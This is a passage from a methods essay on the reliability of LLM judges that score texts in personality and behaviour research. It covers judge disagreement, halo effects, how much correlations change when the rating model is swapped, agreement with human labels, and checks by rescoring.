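The stored outputs may explain the disagreement. Suppose the researcher reads the 20 conversations on which A and C differ most, and many contain replies such as "Tuesday is fine, but only after six". Judge A scores this as compliance, while judge C scores it as bargaining. If agreeable tenants tend to attach conditions where others refuse, the two judges' scores will produce different correlations. The researcher can decide whether a conditional yes counts as compliance and score the texts again. But the researcher would be making that decision after seeing the results, so the new correlation needs confirming with other tenants.

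### Reading a study that used one judge

Most published studies will not have followed this procedure, but a reader can still learn a good deal by checking how each variable was scored. If the trait score comes from a questionnaire, the judge has less influence on the correlation. If one judge scored both variables, perhaps in a single prompt, halo could account for some of the correlation, so even a strong one is weaker evidence that the trait and behaviour are related.

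Larger correlations are more likely to hold up when the rating model changes, but the published interval is a poor guide to whether they will. With 1,000 people, a correlation of .12 has an interval from .06 to .18, which excludes zero. In the persona study by Wu and colleagues, though, replacing one model with another changed correlations by about .15 on average, enough to reduce .12 to zero. A correlation of .50 would still be well above zero after a change of that size. The .15 is only a rough guide, since something other than rating may have contributed to it.

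Reference labels deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Cheng and colleagues show that a judge's agreement with human labels can rise because the judge is right more often or because it makes the same mistakes as the people. When models labelled what speakers in customer-service dialogues were trying to do, they mostly agreed better with annotators who hadn't helped develop the guidelines than with those who had, even though the annotators who hadn't helped agreed with one another at only .23, compared with .61 for those who had. High agreement with hurried or untrained coders may therefore mean that the judge shares their mistakes.

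A study is more convincing when it checks its ratings against measurements from outside the text. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, participants spent a minute describing their day, every day for about two weeks. Six models scored the diaries for signs of mental health problems, and the researchers compared the scores with questionnaires and clinical interviews.

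Finally, the reader can check whether anyone could score the texts again. If the texts and prompt are public, a partial check takes little work. With two judges whose scores correlate at about .6, rescoring 200 randomly chosen texts would estimate the difference between the trait-behaviour correlations they produce to within about .12 either way. That is enough to detect a difference as large as the one between judges A and C, but not a small one. If the texts are private, the prompt is missing and the model is no longer available, the reader has to take the result on trust.

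A single-judge result may still be correct. In the persona study, the six expected pairs kept their direction under all three models. Even if a second judge gave a conflicting result, the first could be right, because the second might be less accurate. But a single-judge study has no measure of how much the choice of judge affected its result. Until someone measures this, readers can name the judge when they cite the finding, for example, "in GPT-4o's ratings, agreeable people were less aggressive".
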